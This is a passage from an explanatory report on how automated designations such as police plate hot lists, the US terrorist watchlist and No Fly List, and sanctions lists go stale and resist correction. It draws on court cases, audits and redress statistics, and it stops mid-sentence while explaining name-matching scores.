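# How persistent automated designations go stale and resist correction

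## How a stored label comes to be wrong and stay wrong

Governments, companies and, more recently, AI agents store labels about people, places and things, such as terrorism suspect, sanctioned company, bad debtor, stolen car or military target. Other people and systems look up those labels, sometimes many years later, and act on them. For example, an airline refuses to issue a boarding pass, a bank freezes an account, or police surround a car. Some labels were wrong from the start and others have gone out of date, and both kinds can remain in use long after someone has noticed the mistake.

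A small case illustrates most of the process. In June 2026, four police cars boxed in the motoring journalist Joel Feder and his wife in a shop car park in Plymouth, Minnesota, because officers believed that the Range Rover he was test-driving had stolen plates. As Feder recounts in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* (2026), the carmaker had lost a plate numbered 34 03 DTM at a photo shoot in Los Angeles and reported it missing, but the police record listed only 34 DTM. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in small type. Cameras made by Flock, which police forces across the United States use to read plates, did not register the small digits and had been flagging his car for days.

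The Plymouth officers worked all this out in about an hour, but only the Los Angeles police could correct the entry. One officer advised Feder to drive straight home and leave the car there, since the police in the next town would probably stop him again.

### The life of a designation

A *designation* is a stored label on a person, organisation or place that triggers consequences whenever a system looks it up. A number plate on a police "hot list" is a simple example, because the plate stands in for whoever is driving. The labelled person normally has no part in the decision to apply the label. *Designating the Dangerous*, a law article that compares terrorist watch lists with the blacklists of the McCarthy era, calls this "ex parte labeling". The article puts roadside and airport searches in the same category but describes watch lists as more formal and less tied to a situation. An officer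 who stops a driver on a hunch can drop it, but one who acts on a list is relying on a judgement that someone else made earlier and elsewhere.

A designation begins when an officer, an analyst or a piece of software nominates someone for a label. If the nomination passes whatever test applies, the keeper of the list stores the label. The next step is *propagation*, the copying of the designation, or of conclusions drawn from it, into other systems. A system then compares a traveller, a payment or a number plate with the stored entries, and a match leads to action. Review and removal should complete the cycle, and lists differ most at this stage.

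Los Angeles police cars with automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), for instance, receive alerts from three hot lists with different rules for removal, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). An entry in the state justice department's database stays until someone finds the vehicle and the agency that entered the plate removes it. Entries by the county sheriff have no automatic end date. Entries that the city police make by hand lapse after three days under an *expiry rule*, which deletes a designation after a set time unless someone renews it. The alert does not immediately show why a plate is on a list, so officers have to look that up before they approach the car.

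Two other processes can remove a stored designation. *Revalidation* checks it against current facts without waiting for a complaint. *Redress* corrects it only after the affected person complains, appeals or sues. Both depend on getting the *ground truth*, the actual current facts rather than the recorded ones, to someone who can change the record. In Plymouth, everyone in the car park knew the ground truth within the hour, but the entry did not change.

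People who act on an entry seldom have much reason to doubt it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the several layers of review in terrorist watch-list nominations give the lists a "veneer of objectivity" and so more credibility than they deserve. An airline clerk or a border guard sees the outcome of those reviews but not the reasoning behind it.

### Three kinds of fault

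An *entry error* is a designation that was already wrong when it was recorded. A *stale entry* was justified when it was recorded but no longer fits the facts. A *false match* is a designation applied to the wrong person or thing, usually because of a similar name or, for cars, a similar plate.

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) lists 36 incidents, including an entry error, a stale entry and a false match. The institute is a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers. The entry error occurred in Cherry Hills, Colorado, where officers put the wrong man's plate on a hot list and police then stopped him repeatedly. The stale entry led to a stop in Hercules, California, where nobody updated the hot list after a stolen rental car was recovered, and police held the next driver and his brother at gunpoint. The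 false match occurred in Toledo, Ohio, where a camera misread a 7 as a 2, though the hot list entry itself may have been correct. Police set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours.

The best-known stale entry in American law is the arrest warrant in the Supreme Court case *Herring v. United States* (2009). Police arrested Bennie Dean Herring after a clerk reported that the warrant was active. Fifteen minutes after the clerk's report, they learned that it had been recalled five months earlier, according to a digest by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2009).

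A remedy for one fault can be useless against another. Requiring stronger evidence at nomination prevents entry errors but not staleness, because a stale entry would have passed the stricter test. Revalidation and expiry rules address staleness, and they can also catch entry errors if the reviewer rechecks the facts and not just the paperwork. A false match requires a fuller identifier (a whole plate number, a date of birth) or a human check before anyone acts. Deleting the entry would be a mistake, because it is correct about its real subject. Feder's case combined an entry error with a false match, and correcting either would probably have spared him the stop.

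The mix of the three faults varies from system to system. Camera misreads account for about a third of the mistakes the Institute for Justice collected, but for 71% of the 1,427 alerts that Flock cameras sent to police in Roseville, California, over two years. In Los Angeles, the Inspector General counted 161 alerts in August and September 2025 in which officers confirmed that the plate matched but later found that the car was not stolen, against 337 recoveries of stolen cars. Since officers had confirmed the plates, misreads can explain few if any of the 161, which leaves entries that were wrong from the start or had gone stale. The police department mostly blames stale entries. In a reply quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, it said that such cases "generally result from the timing of record updates outside of the Department's control", meaning that other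 forces or the owners are slow to clear a plate. That explanation is convenient for the department, but it fits the removal rules described above. The counts are rough because officers often logged the wrong outcome or none, and the Inspector General warns against treating the data as complete.

### How fast a list goes stale

Stored records grow stale even when no one does anything, and a simple model from web search describes how fast. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina studied how often a search engine must revisit web pages to keep its stored copies current. A watch list is also a stored copy of facts, in this case about people.

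Suppose the facts behind each entry change at random, at an average rate of λ per year. An entry that was right at the last check is still right t years later with probability e^(−λt). If someone rechecks every entry every T years, the share of correct entries starts at 100% after each check and slides to e^(−λT) just before the next. Averaging over the interval gives (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) for the correct share. The average stale share is the remainder:

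1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

With λ = 0.1, roughly one entry in ten goes out of date each year. The middle column of the table applies the formula. The right-hand column uses Cho and Garcia-Molina's result that the stale share is λT/(1 + λT) when a keeper does the same number of checks but picks entries at random, so that some are checked twice in quick succession and others go unchecked for decades.

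| Average time between checks | Stale share, fixed schedule | Stale share, random picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 9% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 5 years | 21% | 33% |
| 10 years | 37% | 50% |

Among entries that nobody checks, 63% are stale after ten years, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. When checks are frequent compared with the rate of change, the formula comes to about λT/2, so checking twice as often halves the staleness. A keeper who rechecks an entry only when it happens to come up, at a border crossing or a traffic stop, is closer to random picking (the right-hand column) than to a schedule, and at short intervals gets nearly twice the staleness for the same number of checks.

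The model makes several assumptions that do not hold for real lists. It assumes that a fact that has ceased to hold never becomes true again, though a man may leave a gang and later rejoin. Such reversals would make the true stale share lower. It also assumes that every entry was correct at first, so errors made at entry add to the share of entries that are wrong. It treats all entries as changing at the same rate. Its most generous assumption is that checks are perfect. If yearly checks caught only half of the stale entries they covered, the long-run stale share would be about 13% instead of 5%. The model's assumption that changes happen at random held up well when Cho and Garcia-Molina tested it on 270 websites over four months. That result may not carry over to suspects or buildings, however, and the value of λ for a real watch list is mostly a guess.

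### Why complaints correct so little

Many list keepers rely on people to challenge wrong labels instead of rechecking the labels themselves. This seems reasonable because the person on the list has the strongest motive to find a mistake, but a correction has to succeed at several steps in a row.

A fairer appeals process helps the people who appeal, but it corrects few of a list's errors if most of the people wrongly listed never complain. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people are wrongly on a list, and 300 of them (30%) know it. A fifth of those 300 complain, and a third of the 60 complaints succeed, so 20 people get off the list, or 2% of the errors. If every complaint succeeded, the total would rise to 60, or 6%, and 940 wrong entries would remain.

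Health insurance refusals offer a limited analogy. A refusal is a one-off decision rather than a stored label, and it should be easier to correct because patients or their doctors usually learn of it. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people, insurers require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals that year and won, fully or in part, 80.7% of those appeals. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of refusals.

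An outside check suggests that far fewer than 80.7% of all refusals were wrong. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, reviewers examined a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, more than eight in ten appeals succeeded, by KFF's count.

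The gap arises because the people who appeal tend to be those with a strong case, good paperwork or a persistent doctor. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the original refusal may have been correct given what the insurer had then. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), insurers also have reasons to give way, because an appeal they reject goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts their public ratings. Success rates in that analysis ranged from 36% for long-term care hospitals to 95% for skilled nursing facilities.

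The success rate of complaints does not show how many entries on a list are wrong. Suppose one list of 1,000 names has 50 wrong entries and another has 500. If ten people with excellent evidence complain about each list and eight of them win, both lists have a success rate of 80%. A low success rate may mean that the list is accurate, or that complainants cannot see the evidence against them. Only checking a random sample of entries against ground truth gives the error rate.

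### Wrongly keeping and wrongly removing

A reviewer can err by keeping a wrong entry or by removing a right one. If p is the probability that the entry is right, K is the harm from wrongly keeping it and R is the harm from wrongly removing it, then keeping it has an expected harm of (1 − p)K and removing it has an expected harm of pR. Keeping it is therefore better when p is greater than K/(K + R). If a wrong removal is 99 times as bad as a wrong retention, the reviewer should keep any entry with more than a 1% chance of being right. This policy could be sensible even if most of the entries on the list were wrong.

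The risk of missing a real threat is a serious reason to keep labels in place, and there are precedents in terrorism. Kahan (2017) cites the lack of an integrated watch list as one of the reasons the US government failed to stop the attacks of 11 September 2001. A Senate review of the December 2009 attempt to blow up an airliner found that the bomber was in a general intelligence database but not in the screening database or on the No Fly List, according to Salon's *America's clueless terrorism crusade* (2014). Both were failures to list someone, not wrongful removals, but an official who removes a name risks the same kind of disaster, and the file would show who approved the removal.

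The weak point in the argument is K. When an entry is wrongly kept, the harm falls mostly on the person listed, who may lose a job or a loan, or face a drawn gun, as happened in nearly two-thirds of the cases in the Institute for Justice's original count. Little of it reaches the list keeper. In *Herring*, both sides agreed that the arrest was unconstitutional, but the Court let the prosecution use the evidence because the bookkeeping mistake was negligent, not reckless or systemic. A keeper who counts only the harm to itself will set K near zero, and the threshold for keeping an entry then drops to almost nothing. Bernstein (2013), in *The Hidden Costs of Terrorist Watch Lists*, argues that these incentives lead agencies to list more people than necessary and not to check their work. That year she told The New York Times, in remarks reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *The New York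 Times Sunday Review quotes UB law expert* (2013), that there was "no indication" of regular reviews of how well the listings predicted conduct. She also argues that the harm extends well beyond the people listed, to agents, agencies and public policy.

A screening system can sometimes spare innocent people without missing guilty ones. Early airline screening compared little more than names, and the Heritage Foundation's *Correcting False Positives* observed that it therefore stopped the wrong travellers and missed known terrorists. Checking dates of birth as well would have helped with both problems.

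Which mistake does more harm also depends on the label. If a stolen car is dropped from a hot list too early, the owner may never get it back, but if it stays on too long, police can end up stopping the owner at gunpoint. That danger is a good argument for the three-day limit that the Los Angeles police put on their manual entries, and it is hard to reconcile with the sheriff's entries, which have no end date.

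## The US No Fly List and terrorist watchlist

The US government keeps a central list of known and suspected terrorists, officially called the Terrorist Screening Dataset but usually known as the terrorist watchlist. The No Fly List is part of it. In 2024 the watchlist held more than a million names, mostly of foreigners. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* reports that about 6,000 of those listed were Americans, citing a count by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal body charged with overseeing counterterrorism programmes.

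Officials can add a name on modest evidence, and they seldom tell the person. Both practices have serious arguments in their favor, but together they make mistakes hard to find.

### How a name gets on the list

An intelligence or law enforcement agency first nominates someone to the watchlist. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two routes. International terrorism nominations go first to the National Counterterrorism Center, which stores the supporting evidence in its own classified database. The FBI alone handles purely domestic cases. Both routes end at the Threat Screening Center, which accepts or rejects each nomination. The FBI runs this office with other departments, and it was called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025.

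The test for an entry is reasonable suspicion that the person is a known or suspected terrorist, which includes people who prepare for or aid terrorism as well as those who carry it out. US police need roughly the same level of suspicion to stop someone briefly in the street, and much more to make an arrest. An entry can therefore meet the test even if the person is probably innocent.

The consequences depend on which subset of the watchlist the centre chooses. GAO describes five.

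| Subset | Who belongs in it | Examples of effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People under reasonable suspicion who also meet a further test of dangerousness | No flights to, from, within or over the United States |
| Selectee List | People under reasonable suspicion who also meet criteria that the government keeps secret | Enhanced airport screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People under reasonable suspicion | The same as for the Selectee List |
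| Other Known or Suspected Terrorists | People under reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Watchlist Exceptions | People connected to a suspect but not under reasonable suspicion themselves | Citizens may lose benefits such as quicker airport screening; permanent residents may face closer immigration checks |

To be placed on the No Fly List, a person must also meet one of four criteria, only the first of which concerns aviation. Judge Karen Henderson (2026) lists them in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche*, a ruling for the federal appeals court in Washington. The person must pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, of domestic terrorism against the homeland, of international terrorism against a US government facility abroad, or of violent terrorism that he or she is "operationally capable" of carrying out.

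The centre then sends extracts of the list to other agencies, which is the system's purpose. Officials consult the extracts when they issue passports and visas, vet transport workers, grant security clearances and check gun buyers. Police officers who stop a listed driver for speeding see an instruction to approach with caution and call the centre, and the FBI instructs them not to tell the driver about the listing.

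### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

The best-documented mistake in the watchlist's history began in November 2004, when Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled out a form nominating Rahinah Ibrahim for the watchlist. Ibrahim was a Malaysian architect working towards a doctorate at Stanford University. Judge William Alsup (2014) reconstructed the events in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* after a five-day trial.

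Kelley used the entry form for an FBI file that covered violent gangs as well as terrorist organisations. Agents were supposed to tick the lists on which the subject should *not* appear, but Kelley thought that ticking a list would add her to it. He meant to put Ibrahim on the Selectee List, the State Department's visa lookout system and the lists that the US shares with Canada and Australia. Instead he kept her off all four and put her on the No Fly List and a border inspection database. He discovered the mistake in September 2013, almost nine years later, when he gave sworn testimony before the trial.

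On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She had asked for a wheelchair because she was recovering from surgery, and her 14-year-old daughter was with her. The airline found her on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her, drove her to a holding cell and kept her there for about two hours. An official then told her that her name was off the list, and she flew the next day.

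The government corrected the No Fly entry almost at once, but not the other listings that had resulted from Kelley's nomination. Ibrahim remained on the central watchlist, the Selectee List and the visa lookout system. The day after her arrest, a State Department visa official wrote to a colleague about a stack of pending visa revocations, including hers, that were based on entries in the same FBI file. The official noted that the cases contained "virtually no derogatory information", and that the only way to learn why the FBI was interested in each person was to phone the agent concerned. Nobody had time for that. The officials decided to treat the existence of an investigation as sufficient evidence, and revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January.

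Another official, asked about the case in February, guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a visa and said the idea was "to revoke first and resolve the issues later". Ibrahim learned of the revocation in March 2005, when she tried to fly back to see a thesis adviser and a seriously ill friend. She had still not been able to return at the time of the trial.

Her status changed repeatedly over the next few years. Officials took her off the Selectee List in December 2005 and, at about the same time, added her to the Canadian and Australian lists. In February 2006 a government agent asked for her removal from every list because the case was closed and she had no link to terrorism. Officials removed her from the central watchlist that September, put her back in March 2007 and removed her again in May. At trial, the government did not explain the Canadian and Australian listings or the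 2007 relisting. In October 2009 it put her back on the central watchlist under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard, and she was still on it when the trial began.

Ibrahim sued in January 2006. A trial court dismissed her claims against the federal agencies that year, and an appeals court partly revived them in 2008. The trial court dismissed the remaining claims in 2009 because she was a foreigner who had left the country voluntarily. The appeals court reversed that decision in 2012, holding that her years at Stanford and her continuing work with American colleagues gave her enough of a connection to the United States to sue. The government then withheld documents as state secrets. It assured Judge Alsup that it would not use the withheld evidence to win, but changed its position shortly before trial. The appeals court later wrote that Ibrahim's attempts to obtain evidence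 had met "stubborn opposition at every turn". Alsup had to clear the courtroom at least ten times during the trial. Ibrahim's request for a visa to attend had failed. Her elder daughter, a US citizen and a witness, missed her flight to the trial after a watchlist match led officials to send the airline a message headed "possible no board request". The watchlist entry concerned her eligibility to enter the country, a test that does not apply to citizens, and officials corrected it the following day.

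By the end of the trial the government conceded that Ibrahim had never been a threat. Alsup ordered it to trace the 2004 mistake through every database that received data from the watchlist, including those shared with Canada and Australia. Officials had to delete the wrong designation from each database or attach a note that nobody should rely on it, and then swear that they had done so. He reasoned that correcting the central record would not be enough because agencies such as the State Department kept separate copies. He compared information on the watchlist to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He also ordered the government to tell Ibrahim that she was not on the No Fly List.

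She was still not allowed into the country. Alsup read the classified evidence behind the 2009 visa refusal and found that it did not come from Kelley's form and would, if accurate, justify the refusal. He noted that some legal grounds for refusing a visa do not require the applicant to be dangerous. One covers the spouses and children of people excluded over recent terrorist activity. He also held that the executive branch could make secret exceptions to the reasonable-suspicion standard, because the standard was its own policy, not a law.

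Kelley ticked the wrong boxes by mistake, but that error does not settle whether Ibrahim belonged on any list. He had meant to nominate her to four of them, and two years later the government decided that she did not meet the standard. The public record does not show whether Kelley's original suspicion was unfounded or whether the FBI had looked into it and ruled it out.

### Old records, and the pressure to list

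Audits from the same decade suggest that out-of-date entries were a routine problem. In a 2007 follow-up audit of the screening centre, the Justice Department's inspector general tested 105 records that had already been through the centre's routine quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. FBI policy generally required agents to take people off the watchlist when they closed a terrorism case. In 2009 the inspector general examined a sample of closed cases and found that agents had removed people late in 72% of them and not at all in 8%.

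That second audit, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), also covered 68,669 identities that the FBI had on the list. About 35% were linked to cases without a current terrorism classification. Some of those people may still have been dangerous, since a closed or reclassified case does not prove innocence, and the figures are weak evidence about the list today. Entries could go stale because removing a name was a separate task from closing a case, and agents had much less reason to do it.

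The same auditors also found that in 15% of the terrorism investigations they sampled, agents had not nominated someone to the watchlist whom FBI policy required them to nominate. On 25 December 2009, seven months after the audit appeared, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear on a flight to Detroit with nearly 300 people on board. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the previous month, but he was not on the watchlist.

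The Associated Press reported in February 2012 that the government had lowered the standard for the No Fly List and searched its files for people who met the new one. People no longer had to be a threat to aviation to qualify, and the list had grown from about 10,000 names to 21,000 in a year.

The reaction was understandable, since Abdulmutallab's case had shown officials the harm a missing entry could cause. But it addressed only one of the two failures in the audit. Wrong entries could also cause harm, as Ibrahim's arrest had shown, and the lawsuit that followed her arrest was then in its fourth year.

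### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

The government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the watchlist. According to GAO, the government reasons that people who learn their status may work out how it found them, and could then change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. Alsup accepted much of this, even though he had just found that the government had wronged Ibrahim. He wrote that telling everyone before listing them would help terrorists, and that the government should be free to keep its lists secret until it takes some concrete action against a person.

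The argument is strongest for suspects who don't know they are being watched. It is much weaker once an airline has refused to let someone board, because that person already suspects the truth and official silence mainly prevents them from contesting it. Even so, silence remained the policy for the No Fly List until a court intervened.

Travellers who think they are on a list by mistake can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Before 2015, the programme passed each complaint to the screening centre and then wrote to tell the traveller that the review was complete, without revealing whether they had been listed or whether anything had changed. Ibrahim waited about a year for a similar letter under an earlier version of the programme. In it, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) said it had modified her records "where" a correction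 was warranted.

In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen citizens and permanent residents, four of them military veterans, challenged the practice. All had been unable to board flights and had applied to DHS TRIP, according to the court's *Opinion and Order* (2014). The judge ruled that the process violated their right to due process. That October, the government told seven of them that they were not on the No Fly List. Some of the seven had waited more than four years to find out. In 2015 the government changed the procedure for everyone else.

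Henderson describes the new procedure as having three stages. First, the screening centre checks whether the traveller is really on the list or only resembles someone who is, and DHS TRIP tells those on the No Fly List that they are on it. Second, they can ask for the reasons, receive an unclassified summary where one is possible, and submit their own evidence. Third, if the centre still wants to keep them on the list, the case goes to the head of the TSA, who reviews all the information from both sides and can keep the person on the list, order removal or send the case back to the centre. In 2019 an appeals court upheld this procedure as the government had applied it to the last of the *Latif* plaintiffs.

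Little has changed for people in the other four subsets. GAO reports that US citizens and residents typically do not know their watchlist status, and that freedom of information requests usually produce heavily redacted documents or a refusal to confirm that any exist. The Expanded Selectee List requires less evidence than the No Fly List, so its entries are presumably more often wrong, yet the people on it have no right to learn that they are listed.

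### What happens to complaints

According to DHS TRIP records obtained by GAO, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents filed about 20,000 inquiries from 7 December 2021 to 30 September 2023. The vast majority were unrelated to the watchlist, such as those from people picked at random for extra screening. Only 289, or about 1.5%, concerned someone who was on the watchlist or whom officials had confused with someone on it.

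| Outcome | Inquiries |
|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 |
| Removal from the watchlist | 88 |
| Move to a less severe subset | 9 |
| False match: the person was never on the list | 21 |

Excluding the 21 false matches, 268 people were on the watchlist when they complained. The government removed 88 of them (33%) and downgraded another nine, so 36% obtained some improvement.

Two-thirds of listed complainants got nothing, but some of them presumably belonged on the list, so the figure does not show that redress fails. Success for every complainant would also be alarming, because it would suggest that none of them should have been listed. The people who complain are not a random sample of the watchlist, so the figure does not show that a third of the list is wrong either.

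Removal also does not prove that the original listing was a mistake. GAO describes three ways a person can be on the list without good reason. Two are entry errors, in which the information against someone turns out to be inaccurate or officials have added an innocent traveller's details to a real suspect's record. The third is a stale entry, in which the person's circumstances have changed, for example because he or she has broken off contact with a suspect. GAO does not say how many of the 88 removals fell into each group.

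The 171 unchanged cases are also hard to interpret. At the time of the Ibrahim trial, the centre's redress staff reviewed complaints from existing records without doing their own investigation, and they did not always contact the nominating agency. A reviewer who rereads the same file will often reach the same conclusion, even when the file is wrong. Staff at the second and third stages see evidence from the complainant, but the complainant has to guess what the unclassified summary leaves out.

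GAO withheld the number of Americans on the watchlist because the agencies considered it sensitive, but the oversight board's count of about 6,000 allows a rough estimate of the share who complained. If that count is close to the total for 2021 to 2023, about 4% of listed Americans complained over those 22 months, and about 1.5% (88 people) were removed. The true shares may be smaller, since GAO's figures include permanent residents and the board's count may not. Either way, few people on the list complain, for the same reasons that few do in other systems that rely on complaints to find errors.

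Very few people used the later stages. Nine asked for more information about why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of September 2023, the government had moved one of them to a less severe subset, and the other eight cases were still open. One person asked for a decision by the head of the TSA and stayed on the list. Nine cases are too few to support a success rate, but with eight still open, it is reasonable to ask how long the process takes. The agencies had no overall deadline for it, and GAO recommended that they set one.

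False matches made up just 7% of the watchlist-related inquiries and are the easiest fault to fix. Without changing the suspect's entry, TSA can add the traveller to a "cleared list" and issue a number to enter when booking flights, and border officers can create a record that overrides the match.

### Reviews that nobody timed

The screening centre and the nominating agencies review entries periodically, and these reviews, rather than complaints, are supposed to be the main safeguard. The centre is supposed to review entries for US citizens and residents twice a year. Henderson notes that it can also remove anyone at any time and sometimes does.

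In principle, this is a strong form of revalidation. If one entry in ten went out of date every year, perfect checks every six months would leave about 2.5% of entries stale at any time, or 150 of the 6,000 Americans. A few hundred more would go stale and be caught each year. If people with stale entries were much more likely than others to complain, they could account for most of the 88 removals, so the removals are not by themselves evidence that the reviews were failing.

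However, other evidence of weakness comes from GAO, which recommended that the screening centre start monitoring whether it did its twice-yearly reviews on time, and that the National Counterterrorism Center set up a process to review its own nominations of Americans every year. GAO also told the counterterrorism centre to set time limits for removing or changing records, and to check whether it met them. An organisation that does not track its reviews may still be doing them, but it cannot show that it is, and it will be slow to notice if they lapse.

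Some people lose a security clearance or a transport worker's credential because of the watchlist and appeal to the agency that refused them. GAO also recommended that the screening centre respond to such appeals by getting updated information from the nominating agency and reconsidering the entry. Otherwise a person could win the appeal but stay on the watchlist.

GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in March 2025, and the agencies agreed with all of them. By August 2025 they had completed one, which involved the intelligence office at Homeland Security monitoring its deadlines for handling complaints. The other 23 were still open, and GAO's public summary gives no later status. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence told GAO that it prioritizes reviewing Americans' records and was working with the other agencies to make redress faster and more accountable.

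Outside scrutiny has meanwhile weakened. The oversight board published its report on the watchlist, with its own recommendations, on 23 January 2025. Within weeks, the Trump administration had dismissed all three of the board's Democratic members (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*).

### What the courts will and will not do

Court rulings give people much more protection against a flight ban than against other effects of the watchlist. In *Elhady v. Kable*, the leading case on those other effects, 23 people sued over delays and searches at airports and borders. In 2019 a federal trial judge ruled that the watchlist violated the constitutional rights of the people on it, according to Michigan Public's *CAIR Michigan calls U.S. terror watch list ruling a 'landmark decision'* (2019). Two years later an appeals court unanimously reversed the ruling and ordered the judge to rule for the government.

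The appeals court held that delays of this kind did not take away any liberty that the Constitution protects. Israel Hayom's *Appeals court upholds constitutionality of terror watchlist* (2021) quotes Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who wrote that the watchlist was "no program of marginal consequence" and was central to the effort to prevent "irretrievable loss". Two other federal appeals courts had already upheld the watchlist, as the legal publication Lawfare noted at the time.

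The Supreme Court's ruling in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) deals with a narrower problem, whether taking someone off the No Fly List ends their lawsuit over being on it. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued over his place on the list. After four years of litigation, the FBI removed him without explanation and promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". The government argued that there was nothing left to decide, but all nine justices disagreed. In a passage quoted by Jenner & Block, the law firm that represented Fikre, the Court called the government's declaration too "sparse" to show that it would not do the same thing again.

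*Fikre* made it harder for the government to end a lawsuit by quietly removing the plaintiff from the list, but it did not establish that the listing had been wrong or that the government owes anyone an explanation for it. Such removals can be innocent. When someone who has complained to DHS TRIP also sues, the screening centre gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information, and it may then find that the person no longer meets the standard. Outsiders cannot tell a real correction from an attempt to avoid a judgment.

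Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran from Oklahoma, was among the first to benefit from *Fikre*. The government had removed him from the No Fly List during his lawsuit but left him on the wider watchlist, and an appeals court had ordered the dismissal of his No Fly claims. In August 2025, in an opinion by Judge Allison Rushing (2025), the same court revived those claims because of *Fikre* and also let him challenge his watchlist entry. According to Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025), he had a concrete injury because the TSA had refused him credentials he needed to work as a truck driver.

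The 2026 ruling in *Khalid v. Blanche* went the other way, partly because of the reform that followed *Latif*. Saad Bin Khalid, a US citizen who lived in Pakistan, had faced extra searches and long interviews on his trips to the United States since 2012. In 2019 an airline refused to let him board a flight to the United States. He sought redress through DHS TRIP, and the head of the TSA decided to keep him on the No Fly List as someone capable of violent terrorism. Khalid then tried to challenge that decision and his place on the wider watchlist.

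Since 2015 the head of the TSA has made the final No Fly decision, and under federal law only an appeals court can overturn a TSA order. The screening centre maintains the wider watchlist, so challenges to that list must start in a trial court. But nobody can be on the No Fly List without also being on the watchlist. Removing Khalid from the watchlist would therefore remove him from the No Fly List too, and a trial judge who ordered it would in effect overturn the TSA's order. Henderson concluded that the trial court had no power to help him.

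She accepted that the watchlist was harming Khalid. Officials were likely to search him at land borders, which he would have to use because he could not fly, and his wife's visa application had stalled. The appeals court could not order the screening centre to do anything about the watchlist entry either, because the court has power only over the TSA. Someone in Khalid's position apparently has to get the No Fly order removed before fighting the watchlist entry. On the same day, the court rejected his petition against the No Fly order.

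Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented. An appeals court can review the TSA's decision, and did consider Khalid's petition. Papers, Please!, a campaign site that opposes such travel restrictions, therefore overstates the law in *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026) when it argues that the two decisions together deny him "any meaningful review". But an appeals court normally works from the agency's own file. Ibrahim's lawyers discovered the wrongly completed form by questioning an FBI agent under oath, which they could do because her case was before a trial court. The TSA's review of each contested listing might catch a mistake like Kelley's today, but if it did not, someone on the No Fly List would now find the mistake harder to uncover.

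In May 2026 a lawyer for Halil Demir, who runs a nonprofit organisation, asked the federal appeals court in Chicago to let a trial judge examine how Demir apparently came to be on a watchlist. The lawyer told the judges that Demir did not know which agency had put him there or what information it had relied on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Terror Watchlist Case Belongs in District Court, Challenger Says* (2026).

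## Sanctions lists and the name matching built on them

Governments publish their sanctions lists, unlike their secret terrorist watchlists, because a ban on doing business with someone works only if every bank, insurer and exporter knows who is banned. Thousands of companies copy the lists into their own software and search them for names that resemble those of their customers. Sanctions lists are therefore meant to be copied, although copying is what made Rahinah Ibrahim's record so hard to clean up. Most of the alerts these searches produce concern people who are not on any list.

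### What a listing does

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list with the widest reach. Adding someone to it blocks all their property under US jurisdiction, according to the standard wording of an OFAC (2026) notice. The owners keep legal title but cannot sell, spend or move anything, and Americans may not deal with them. The same restrictions apply to any company in which listed people together own at least half, even if the company itself is not listed. Because most dollar payments pass through an American bank, OFAC can cut people off from banking almost anywhere.

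A listing by the UN Security Council's committee on ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida brings an assets freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo (UN, 2026), which every member state must enforce. Other UN committees keep lists for particular conflicts. The European Union copies the UN lists into its own law and adds its own lists, which all member governments must agree on. An EU listing freezes assets in the union, forbids anyone there to supply more, and usually bars the listed person from entering.

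None of these listings requires a conviction or even a criminal charge. In legal theory they are preventive and temporary, which is how officials justify imposing them without trial or warning.

### How a bank looks for listed people

Banks screen new customers and pending payments against sanctions lists. Exact matching would miss too many names, because an Arabic or Russian name has many spellings in Latin letters. Screening systems therefore often use approximate or "fuzzy" matching, as Allen and Hatfield explain in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper. The software gives each pair of names a similarity score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

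The information available for matching can be crude. Until December 2025, the UN's list for Iraq included Munir al Qubaysi. His entry, which the UN (2025) reprinted when removing it, gave a birthplace, a year of birth (1966) and "Syrian Arab Republic" as the address, but no passport or identity number. The aliases the UN rated as good quality included Munir Awad.

A common method, the Levenshtein distance, counts the letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. The similarity score is then

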